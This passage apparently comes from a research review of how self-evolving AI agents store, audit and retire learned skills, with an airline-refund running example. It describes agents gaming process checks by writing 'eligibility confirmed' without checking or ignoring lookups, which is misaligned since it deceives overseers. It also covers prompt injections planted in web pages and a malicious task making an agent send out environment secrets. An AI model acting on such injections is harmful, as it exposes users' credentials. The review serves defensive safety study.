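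Skill-V completed 95.3% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 85.9% of the purchases on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Skill1 completed 97.5% and 82.9%, but its ALFWorld library held 5,000 entries, while Skill-V's held about 200. Without the replay test, Skill-V made 46 revisions instead of 10 and completed only 75.0% of the household tasks. Ten revisions seem too few to explain the whole 20-point gap, so some of it may come from variation between training runs. These tests all measure performance, and Ma and colleagues leave safety requirements as a possible extension.

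### When a success breaks the rule

A corrupt success belongs in the last row of that table because the run fails the rubric but passes on outcome. Under the revision prompt, such a case "indicates an over-restrictive rubric" and may call for relaxing soft criteria or applying the skill more narrowly.

It is right to loosen a criterion after a successful run violates it if the criterion is only a guess about what leads to success. One ALFWorld skill advised the agent not to search the same place twice, and its rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. When a run succeeded despite a brief repetition that did no harm and that nobody had forbidden, the system raised the limit to three.

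Skill-V can wrongly count a trajectory as evidence against a rubric criterion when the criterion protects something the outcome doesn't measure. Suppose an airline's rubric requires an eligibility lookup before every refund. If an agent skips the lookup but the passenger is eligible, the refund fails the rubric and passes on outcome, so Skill-V would count it as evidence against the rule. The replay test offers limited protection because it relies on the same outcomes.

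The next table shows how the replay test performs on three invented batches of refund runs. Each batch contains ten careful runs, all successful, and ten careless ones. For each batch, the table lists the share of disagreements, the share of successes rejected, and the balanced accuracy.

| Failures in the batch | Lookup required | Requirement dropped | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 0.75 | 0%, 0%, 1.00 | Accepts the change |
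| One careless refund | 45%, 47%, 0.76 | 5%, 0%, 0.50 | Rejects the change |
| One careless refund, plus two extra runs that fail for other reasons | 41%, 47%, 0.76 | 5%, 0%, 0.83 | Accepts the change |

If no careless refund in a batch went to an ineligible passenger, all the evidence counts against the rule. With nine in ten passengers eligible, this happens in 35% of batches. When a batch has no failures, Skill-V scores the rubric as if it had rejected them all, which produces the scores of 0.75 and 1.00. If one careless refund did go to an ineligible passenger, the test keeps the rule, because the looser rubric would accept the only failure in the batch. But if the batch also contains two unrelated failures that both rubrics reject, the looser rubric still rejects two of the three, and the test drops the rule.

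Skill-V has other safeguards. A revision must copy a skill's protected constraints exactly, so the words "check eligibility first" could remain in the contract, although a program would no longer enforce them. Under the prompt, a well-supported contract should also change only after repeated evidence, but nine careless refunds that went well would count as such evidence.

Revising rubrics by outcome makes sense on ALFWorld and WebShop, where completing the task is all that counts. A company would need to separate criteria by source. It could use outcomes to revise the criteria that a model inferred from past runs, but only the people responsible for the company's rules should be able to change the criteria from its manual. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation in its formal model, with one quantity for how useful a proposed update is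 and another for the safety and authorization evidence required before the agent keeps it.

### SkillHarness: conditions learned from violations

SkillHarness, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, stores each general strategy with successful sequences of steps that have a visible sign of completion, lessons from failures, and "risk guards". Each guard specifies an action, the evidence the agent needs before taking it, and what to do if the evidence is missing.

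1. The agent explores a site by setting itself tasks, or works through training tasks.
2. At each step, the model that plans its actions reports any risk of breaking the site's written policy.
3. After the run, another model call extracts reusable steps from what worked, lessons from what failed, and guards from the reported risks.
4. On later tasks, the planner reads the guards along with the skill. If the conditions don't hold, it sets aside the stored code and works out the next action afresh.

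A violating run can therefore still contribute a skill if the skill includes the missing condition. In the refund case, the distilled workflow had no branch for refusing, so the guard might require the agent to check that the fare is refundable before paying, and to refuse if it isn't.

The design depends on the planner detecting violations, since a missed one produces no guard. Without a written policy, the system discards the risk reports. The planner also receives at most three risk items per skill, although the skill-writing prompt allows five, so an important guard could be left out.

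SkillHarness is the only one of the three recent designs tested on safety as well as performance. One of its 46 learned skills (2.2%) violated ST-WebAgentBench's policies, compared with the 75.0% for Agent Skill Induction and 43.6% for SkillWeaver given earlier. The paper describes this as a 57.1% reduction, but that number matches the average gap in percentage points. The relative reductions are about 97% and 95%, respectively.

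SkillHarness improved the agent's conduct less than its library. After learning from training tasks, the agent completed 38.9% of the test tasks, and 31.3% without a violation, compared with 17.5% and 14.2% for the agent with no skills. Clean completions therefore more than doubled, but about a fifth of all completions still broke a rule, roughly the same share as without skills. When the agents set their own tasks, that share was 20% with SkillHarness and 25% without skills.

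The clearest evidence for the stored conditions comes from WASP, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in web pages. Removing the conditions raised the rate of successful attacks from 1.2% to 10.8% and lowered task success from 79.8% to 76.2%. This took out the success patterns and lessons along with the guards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the guards' effect. The policy was also unusually well matched to the test, because GPT-5.4 extracted it from the paper that introduced WASP and its rules forbid specific acts such as putting an access token in a link to an attacker's site. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike those seen during learning can still get through.

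### EvolvingBrain: redoing a successful run

*EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats a successful but badly executed trajectory as a draft. The system was built for agents in simulated worlds and learns separately for each model.

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the system keeps both successful and failed runs.
2. For each failure, a model looks for the root cause and writes a "Trap Skill", a warning that describes the signs of the problem, how to fix it and what to avoid. The agent then tries the task again.
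3. For each success, including rescued failures, a model looks for ineffective, repeated or incorrect steps and writes Trap Skills for those too. The agent redoes the task from the beginning with these warnings.
4. The model audits the new run. The system accepts it only if the task succeeded, no known problem came back and no new one appeared. Otherwise the cycle repeats, with a normal limit of three iterations.
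5. The system writes procedures only from accepted runs.

This is a true and demanding process criterion. Averaged over three models, EvolvingBrain raised success by 11.6 points on Minecraft tasks and 8.4 points on DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated scientific investigations. Allowing three iterations instead of one accounted for 3.9 and 3.6 of those points, respectively. The experiments measure only performance. They don't compare procedures from audited successes with procedures from unaudited ones, so the value of the audit itself remains unclear.

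The audit looks mainly for wasted effort and mistakes, so it could misjudge a careful run at the airline desk. An auditor without the refund rules might list the fare lookup as redundant, for the same reason that distillation can drop it. The agent would then redo the task carelessly, skipping the lookup. Redoing tasks also requires an environment that the system can reset, which rules out live bookings.

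### The designs side by side

| Design | What it examines | A success with a faulty process | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-condition gate | Actions, statements and tool replies | Stays out of the library | Agents' conduct, without a library |
| EWAM | Safety, force, path and time | Goes into a diagnostic log | Performance and collisions |
| Skill-V | Recorded actions and observations | May loosen the rubric | Performance |
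| SkillHarness | Policy risks reported at each step | Can yield a skill with a guard | Safety and performance |
| EvolvingBrain | Ineffective, repeated or incorrect steps | The agent redoes the task | Performance |

### What rules and judges miss

Written rules are incomplete, as in the earlier case of the two passengers with the same surname. Cao and colleagues suggest learning unwritten norms from experts' demonstrations or preferences. SkillHarness adds conditions as it meets new situations, but it draws them from a written policy, so it can't supply a rule that nobody has written. An incomplete gate still rejects trajectories that break the rules it covers, but builders may wrongly take a pass as proof of good conduct and stop looking for other faults.

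Judges that check process also make mistakes. Some of the false alarms from Cao and colleagues' judge came from wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. Missed violations matter more for a library, and even with a process check, many corrupt trajectories can enter the store if most of an agent's successes are corrupt. Suppose a gate accepts 90% of clean successes and 20% of corrupt ones. If 27% of an agent's successes are corrupt, as with GPT-5, about 8% of the store will be corrupt. If 78% are corrupt, as in Mistral's airline runs, about 44% of the store will be.

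Code avoids some of these errors when the rule concerns a recorded action, such as the lookup before a refund. It is much less suited to deciding whether an agent described a policy fairly. A sensible gate would check recorded actions with code and use a judge model for questions like fairness.

### Good runs that a strict gate would lose

A rule that requires a fixed sequence of steps will reject runs that follow a better one. If the booking page already displays the fare conditions, an agent can read them there without a separate lookup, but the refund condition would reject its run. The rule should therefore specify what the agent must find out before paying and accept any reliable source for it. Some cases will still need a person to decide. When a candidate skill fails an admission check, Zep's service holds it for human review instead of discarding it.

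A strict gate also leaves fewer examples, which hurts most on tasks the agent seldom completes. EvolvingBrain addresses this by repairing runs instead of discarding them. *CHASE* (2026) describes a robot system that recovers examples an outcome criterion for the whole run would discard. The system judges each segment of a run by its own physical result, so a verified segment can enter the training data even if the whole task later fails.

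A smaller library may reduce performance only slightly. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), a library that never grew beyond its starting set scored 59.3%, only one point below a library that added candidates only if they ran successfully and passed a teacher model's review. Adding every candidate without a filter hurt performance. The starting library was already strong, though, so a system that begins with nothing would probably lose more from strict admission rules.

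### Records that only look careful

An agent may learn to pass the gate without acting carefully. It could make the fare lookup every time and ignore the result, or write "eligibility confirmed" without checking. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the store keeps whatever passes and later runs copy it. The shortcuts in the coding chains became more persuasive in much the same way.

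Builders can partly address this by relying on records that the agent can't write. Skill-V checks executed actions and observations, and Zep weights a confirmation by who submitted it. Builders can also keep the gate's verdict out of the training reward, because rewarding it would directly push the model towards tidy records. Skill-V leaves rubric scores out of the reward by default, and including them lowered ALFWorld success from 95.3% to 93.8%.

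Neither measure detects an agent that makes a real lookup and ignores the result. To catch this, the airline could repeat the request in a sandbox with one fact changed, giving the same passenger a non-refundable fare. A careful agent would refuse the refund, while one that ignores the lookup would still issue it.

### Keeping a violation as a warning

An agent can't learn what to avoid from a run that has been discarded. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reverses the usual write policy by storing only harmful runs. A judge model reads each trajectory and, if it finds harm, records what harm the agent enabled, how the failure happened and which passage proves it. Another model turns the run into short policies, each with the conditions to watch for and the response to give.

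Storing the violating run as an example would be risky, even with a label, because agents tend to repeat what they retrieve and a later distillation could keep the steps but lose the label. The safer entry contains the condition and the correct response and omits the faulty procedure. Zep's rule that failures can support a warning but not a step follows the same logic.

The warning also has to reach the agent in time. EvolvingBrain retrieves its Trap Skills only when there is evidence of failure or lack of progress. This works in Minecraft, where one agent dug down to bedrock without finding iron, received a warning, changed its approach and finished the task. But a careless refund shows no sign of trouble until the money has gone. A warning about breaking a rule should therefore be attached to the action, as SkillHarness's guards are, so that the agent reads it before paying.

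Warnings can make an agent too cautious. Zhao and colleagues found that examples of refusals led agents to turn down harmless requests. The entry for a warning should therefore also record why the warning was added. Li argues that a library must keep the justification for each admitted skill for later maintenance, and the same applies to warnings. If the airline makes all its fares refundable, someone has to be able to find the warning that still tells the agent to refuse.

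## Rechecking and removing skills after they are stored

A lenient admission rule would do less damage if the library could later find and remove bad skills. Later tasks also supply evidence that nobody had at admission. For example, the first refund on a non-refundable ticket would expose the missing lookup in the airline's "process a refund" workflow, if someone noticed the payment. Few systems use this evidence. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, most skill libraries do not retest a stored procedure before an agent calls it.

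### Tools for correcting a library

Correcting a stored skill starts with its provenance, a record of where the skill came from and how it has changed. If the airline discovers the wrong refund, it needs to know which run produced the workflow, who or what revised it, and which later tasks used it. Chalef and colleagues write that when a person deletes a logged event from the Zep service, every skill that cites the event immediately becomes unavailable and the system schedules a repair.

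The library also needs a way to assign credit and blame to skills, usually by counting how often tasks succeed after the agent retrieves each one. *Selm* (2026) includes upvotes and downvotes that adjust the system's confidence in a skill. A library can use such scores to rank a doubtful skill lower in searches. More severe responses are quarantine, which takes the skill out of use but allows it to return, and retirement, which removes it from the active library.

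Removal thresholds differ widely between systems. *SkillMentor* (2026) evicts a skill only if fewer than 5% of the tasks that retrieved it succeed, so a skill stays even if 90% of those tasks fail. The maintenance routine in Hermes uses time instead, marking skills as stale after 30 days and archiving them after 90.

### How SafeEvolve works

SafeEvolve, the defence in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, combines most of these tools and wraps around an existing method for writing skills. (A different paper, from September 2026, also uses the name SafeEvolve.)

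1. The existing method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A model called the critic reads the skill along with its origin, revisions, earlier audits and results in use. It returns a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
3. Another model, the deleter, cuts those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything.
4. The edited skill replaces the proposed one if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. If two rounds of editing fail, the proposed skill enters the library unchanged, with the audit attached.
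5. On later tasks, retrieval weighs each skill's estimated usefulness against its risk.
6. If a task ends in harm, the system adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved for it.
7. After each batch of three tasks, the system retires any skill with two harmful uses or a risk of at least 0.6. It also retires skills that prove unhelpful, and keeps at most 32.

SafeEvolve can edit a skill at admission but can't reject it, so it is a fair test of whether later checks can make up for a lenient admission rule.

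The ban on additions keeps the deleter from cluttering skills with warnings and approval steps, but it also means that SafeEvolve can't repair the refund workflow, which is missing the fare lookup. The critic might not even flag the workflow, because it is instructed not to penalize "the mere absence of defensive boilerplate". It is more likely to flag it if an earlier version included the lookup, since it compares each revision with earlier ones.

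A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more of the useful parts of a skill. Its deleter must keep the harmless steps and the original structure. The edited skill is then replayed on a few harmless tasks, and if it has lost too much usefulness, the original goes into quarantine. A harmful use first lowers a skill's ranking, and repeated harm leads to quarantine and then retirement.

### Harm and usefulness in the new session

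Mao and colleagues tested both versions on SkillMisevo-Bench with the OpenClaw agent and two of the skill-writing methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They also built a control that acted at the same points as SafeEvolve and had the same library size and schedule, but used only utility signals (whether a skill loaded and whether harmless tasks got done). The other two defences are security add-ons for OpenClaw. SecureClaw audits the installation and applies fixed security rules, and ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate monitor.

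| Defence | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill (%) | Carryover harm (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Utility signals only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve had the lowest carryover harm, but its agents' task completion rate was 12.7 points lower than that of agents with no defence. The paper's abstract emphasizes a smaller drop of 0.4 points, which applies to harmless tasks during learning. SafeEvolve-UP recovered nearly all of the lost usefulness.

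Each row covers only 150 tasks. Harm occurred on 32 of them with no defence, 6 with SafeEvolve, 7 with SecureClaw and 8 with SafeEvolve-UP, so the order of the last three means little. SecureClaw did at least as well as SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and completion, although it isn't specifically a method for maintaining skills. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents retrieved unsafe skills much less often. This would matter if a company later gave the library to an agent without SecureClaw's protections.

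In one episode, a malicious task had the agent install a monitoring service that sent out a computer's environment settings, which often include passwords. In a new session, a user asked for a standard software build pipeline with telemetry. The undefended agent retrieved a stored telemetry convention and wrote a pipeline that sent out the settings again. With SafeEvolve, the agent wrote a pipeline that didn't send them. Two of the four skills from the SafeEvolve episode were still unsafe, but the agent retrieved neither in the new session.

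### Removing parts of SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues also removed SafeEvolve's main parts one at a time.

| Version | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill (%) | Carryover harm (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| No deleter | 8.0 | 7.3 | 44.7 |
| No blame for harmful use | 6.7 | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| No retirement for safety | 17.3 | 5.3 | 60.7 |

Removing the deleter affected AutoSkill most, raising its carryover harm from 6.7% to 14.7%, the same rate as with no defence. EvoSkill's harm fell from 1.3% to zero without the deleter, a difference of one task.

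Removing the blame for harmful use left average harm in the new session unchanged, but the share of harmless tasks that ended in harm during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

Retirement reduced task completion the most. Without it, the completion rate was 20 percentage points higher, and harm occurred on only two more of the 150 tasks. The version without retirement had the same carryover harm as SafeEvolve-UP and a higher completion rate. However, its agents later retrieved 144 of the 150 skills that had reached two harmful uses, compared with none when retirement was on. A longer test might therefore make retirement look more worthwhile.

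### What utility signals catch

The utility-only result is good evidence for outcome signals. The control had no information about safety, yet it achieved about three-quarters of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm, and its agents completed the most tasks of any group. However, this is an average, and the results differed sharply between the two methods.

| Defence | AutoSkill: harm (%) | AutoSkill: completed (%) | EvoSkill: harm (%) | EvoSkill: completed (%) |
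|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 66.7 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| Utility signals only | 16.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 6.7 | 46.7 | 1.3 | 34.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 | 41.3 |

Utility signals eliminated EvoSkill's carryover harm but had no effect on AutoSkill's. EvoSkill's unsafe skills probably interfered with ordinary tasks, since completion rose by 24 points with utility signals. If so, removing unhelpful skills would also have removed many unsafe ones. AutoSkill's unsafe skills seem to have been useful. Its agents retrieved them on 45.3% of tasks with or without utility signals, and completed more tasks with the signals.

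The control also had an advantage over an ordinary outcome criterion because it counted only harmless tasks and treated malicious ones as neutral. A check that counts any fulfilled request as a success would have given unsafe skills credit for the malicious tasks they helped complete.

Filtering skills by utility can therefore remove those that are both unsafe and unhelpful, but it tends to keep unsafe skills that are useful. The refund workflow is one of these useful skills because it pays nine out of ten passengers correctly and saves a step each time.

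### Library Drift: retirement by outcome

*Library Drift*, an ICML paper by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), studied a library that relies on outcomes throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote short Python programs for 100 problems that it did not reliably solve alone, with 60 used for learning and 40 for testing. When at least three failures shared a pattern, the system wrote a new skill. Before each problem, a model chose one skill or none.

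Three rules governed the library. The first was a document of guidance on how to write skills, and the next was a limit of 50 active skills. The last was a retirement rule based on a score for each skill:

score = (successes − failures) / uses.

The system retired a skill if it had been used at least 100 times and had a score of −0.10 or lower (a pass rate of 45% or less). Over 100 rounds, the pass rate on the test problems rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. When the system wrote skills but never gave them to the agent, the pass rate hardly changed.

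The other comparisons help explain the gain:

| Change to the system | Gain in pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.328 |
| No guidance on writing skills | 0.187 |
| Best search match used without a model's approval | 0.077 |
| Limit raised to 100 skills | 0.317 |
| Retirement after 20 uses at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 |

The last row shows the danger of removing skills too soon. With only 20 uses, chance strongly affects the score, and the strict rule reduced the library to two active skills. The higher limit produced about the same average gain, but the gain varied much more between runs.

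Zhang and colleagues present retiring skills as one of the essential parts of their method, but none of their eight variants turned retirement off or let the library grow without limit. Their experiment shows that the full method works and that retiring skills too hastily hurts performance, but not how much ordinary retirement contributes.

The score also doesn't account for how hard the problems are. A skill that has no effect would score −0.48 on problems the agent passes 26% of the time. A skill that raised this pass rate to 44% would help a lot, but the system would still retire it after 100 uses.

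The score has the opposite fault for unsafe skills, which it rates too highly. A careless refund workflow that pays correctly nine times in ten scores 0.80, and a delete command that destroys data one time in twenty scores 0.90. Neither would be close to retirement, even if the check recorded every mistake.

### Maintenance of the whole library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats a skill library like a large software project that gathers duplicates, outdated code and parts that no longer fit together. It scores each skill on how useful it is, how many near-copies it has, how often it fails, whether its output suits the skills that depend on it, and whether it has a test for its output. It can merge, repair or retire skills, add missing tests, or insert a converter between two skills. The maintenance follows fixed rules and needs almost no model calls.

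When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven existing agents, success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain went to an agent that chose skills only by search. SkillOps's own agent completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without the maintenance loop. Much of its performance comes from its planner, and some runs relied on correct task details that a deployed agent might not have.

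Neither Library Drift nor SkillOps can show that maintenance removes rule-breaking skills, because both measure only task success. SkillOps's published algorithm retires a skill only if the skill has low usefulness and a duplicate exists. A popular workflow that skips a required check meets neither condition.

The same limit applies to rechecks for outdated skills. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) extract a skill's assumptions about outside services and compare them with current conditions. With the best model, their system found 76% of known breaking changes, and it raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. It could warn the airline that the refund tool has a new format, but not that the workflow never checks the fare.

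### Harm that nobody records

SafeEvolve's two-strike rule is much stricter than a score based on 100 uses, but it still acts only after harm has happened. If one passenger in ten is ineligible, the refund workflow will have made an average of 20 payments by its second wrong one. The delete command will run an average of 40 times and destroy data twice. These figures assume that the system detects every harm. If the airline's check only compares the payment with the requested refund, the strike count will stay at zero.

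A lenient judge model can stop a system from retiring bad skills. *The Blind Curator* (2026) tested this by adding errors to an accurate reward. When the errors were equal in both directions, the system kept retiring bad skills. When enough failures were marked as successes, it stopped doing so, and more data did not help.

The retirement rule in Library Drift shows why. If a judge accepts every success and a share b of the failures, a skill that always fails will appear to succeed at rate b, and the system will never retire it when b is above 45%. A skill that truly succeeds 26% of the time avoids retirement once b exceeds about 26%. In the OSReward tests described earlier, GPT-4o exceeded the 26% threshold and Qwen3-VL-30B exceeded both.

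The average quality of an agent's work may not reveal the problem. In some tests in *The Blind Curator*, quality held steady after skill retirement had stopped working. The paper suggests planting known defects before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. For an airline, these could include refunds issued without a lookup, which would test whether the judge catches broken rules as well as failed tasks.

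### Blaming the right skill

When an agent retrieves several skills for one task, the result doesn't show which one was responsible, so SafeEvolve counts a harmful result against all of them. EvoSkill normally gives the agent every active skill, so two harmful tasks could in principle cause a whole library to be retired. This may partly explain why turning off retirement raised completion so much.

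Shared credit can also protect a harmful skill. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) planted helpful, harmful and irrelevant skills in a team of agents. One method gave credit for whole runs and kept raising the score of a harmful skill, apparently because that skill was present when other skills succeeded. Another method compared groups of runs to assign credit to individual skills, and it restored the performance that the helpful skills had achieved alone.

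Sharing credit among skills may make little difference in some libraries. *SkillForge* normally gives the same reward to all six skills retrieved for a task. When its developers scored each skill separately, the retirement decision changed for 21 of the 290 skills. However, those scores measured task success. When a harm is rare, a system has far fewer chances to identify which of the retrieved skills caused it.

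Harm can't always be traced to an unsafe skill in the log. With no defence, EvoSkill caused harm on 28.0% of new-session tasks, but its agents retrieved a skill the judge considered unsafe on only 25.3%. Either the judge missed some unsafe skills, or skills that looked safe caused harm in combination.

### Skills built on a removed skill

A model often reads existing skills while writing new ones, so a fault can spread before anyone finds its source. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what remains after skills are removed. Over five rounds, their agent worked on 50 command-line tasks and stored every skill it wrote. Its pass rate peaked at 62.3% with 105 skills, then fell to 50.0% with 179.

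Removing the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also removing everything derived from them raised the recovery to 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two more skills, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the original was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven related test tasks.

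Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong for a test this small. The confidence intervals around the pass rates are about 30 points wide, and harmful skills that nobody identified could account for the unrecovered part of the damage. Still, skills derived from a deleted skill can clearly remain after the deletion.

Their alternative is to keep each new skill out of use until it passes a format check, a trial on held-out tasks and a review by a model. A final test admits only skills that improve the group's performance. The resulting library reached 72% task success with 37 skills, ten points above the best round of the library without these checks. Stricter admission did much better here than later removal, although task success was again the measure.

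*OBLIVION* (2026) lists places where a procedure can survive after its entry is deleted, including the agent's memory, old transcripts, archived files and cached code. Its system searches six kinds of storage, logs each deletion, then tracks material derived from the removed skill in case an agent tries to save or run it again.

Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing descendants. They point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the influence might return. A library can make that search easier by recording which skills the model had in its context when it wrote each new one. Shang and colleagues say existing libraries don't keep this record. Without it, the airline could delete "process a refund" and have no way to find the "process a group refund" workflow that was based on it.
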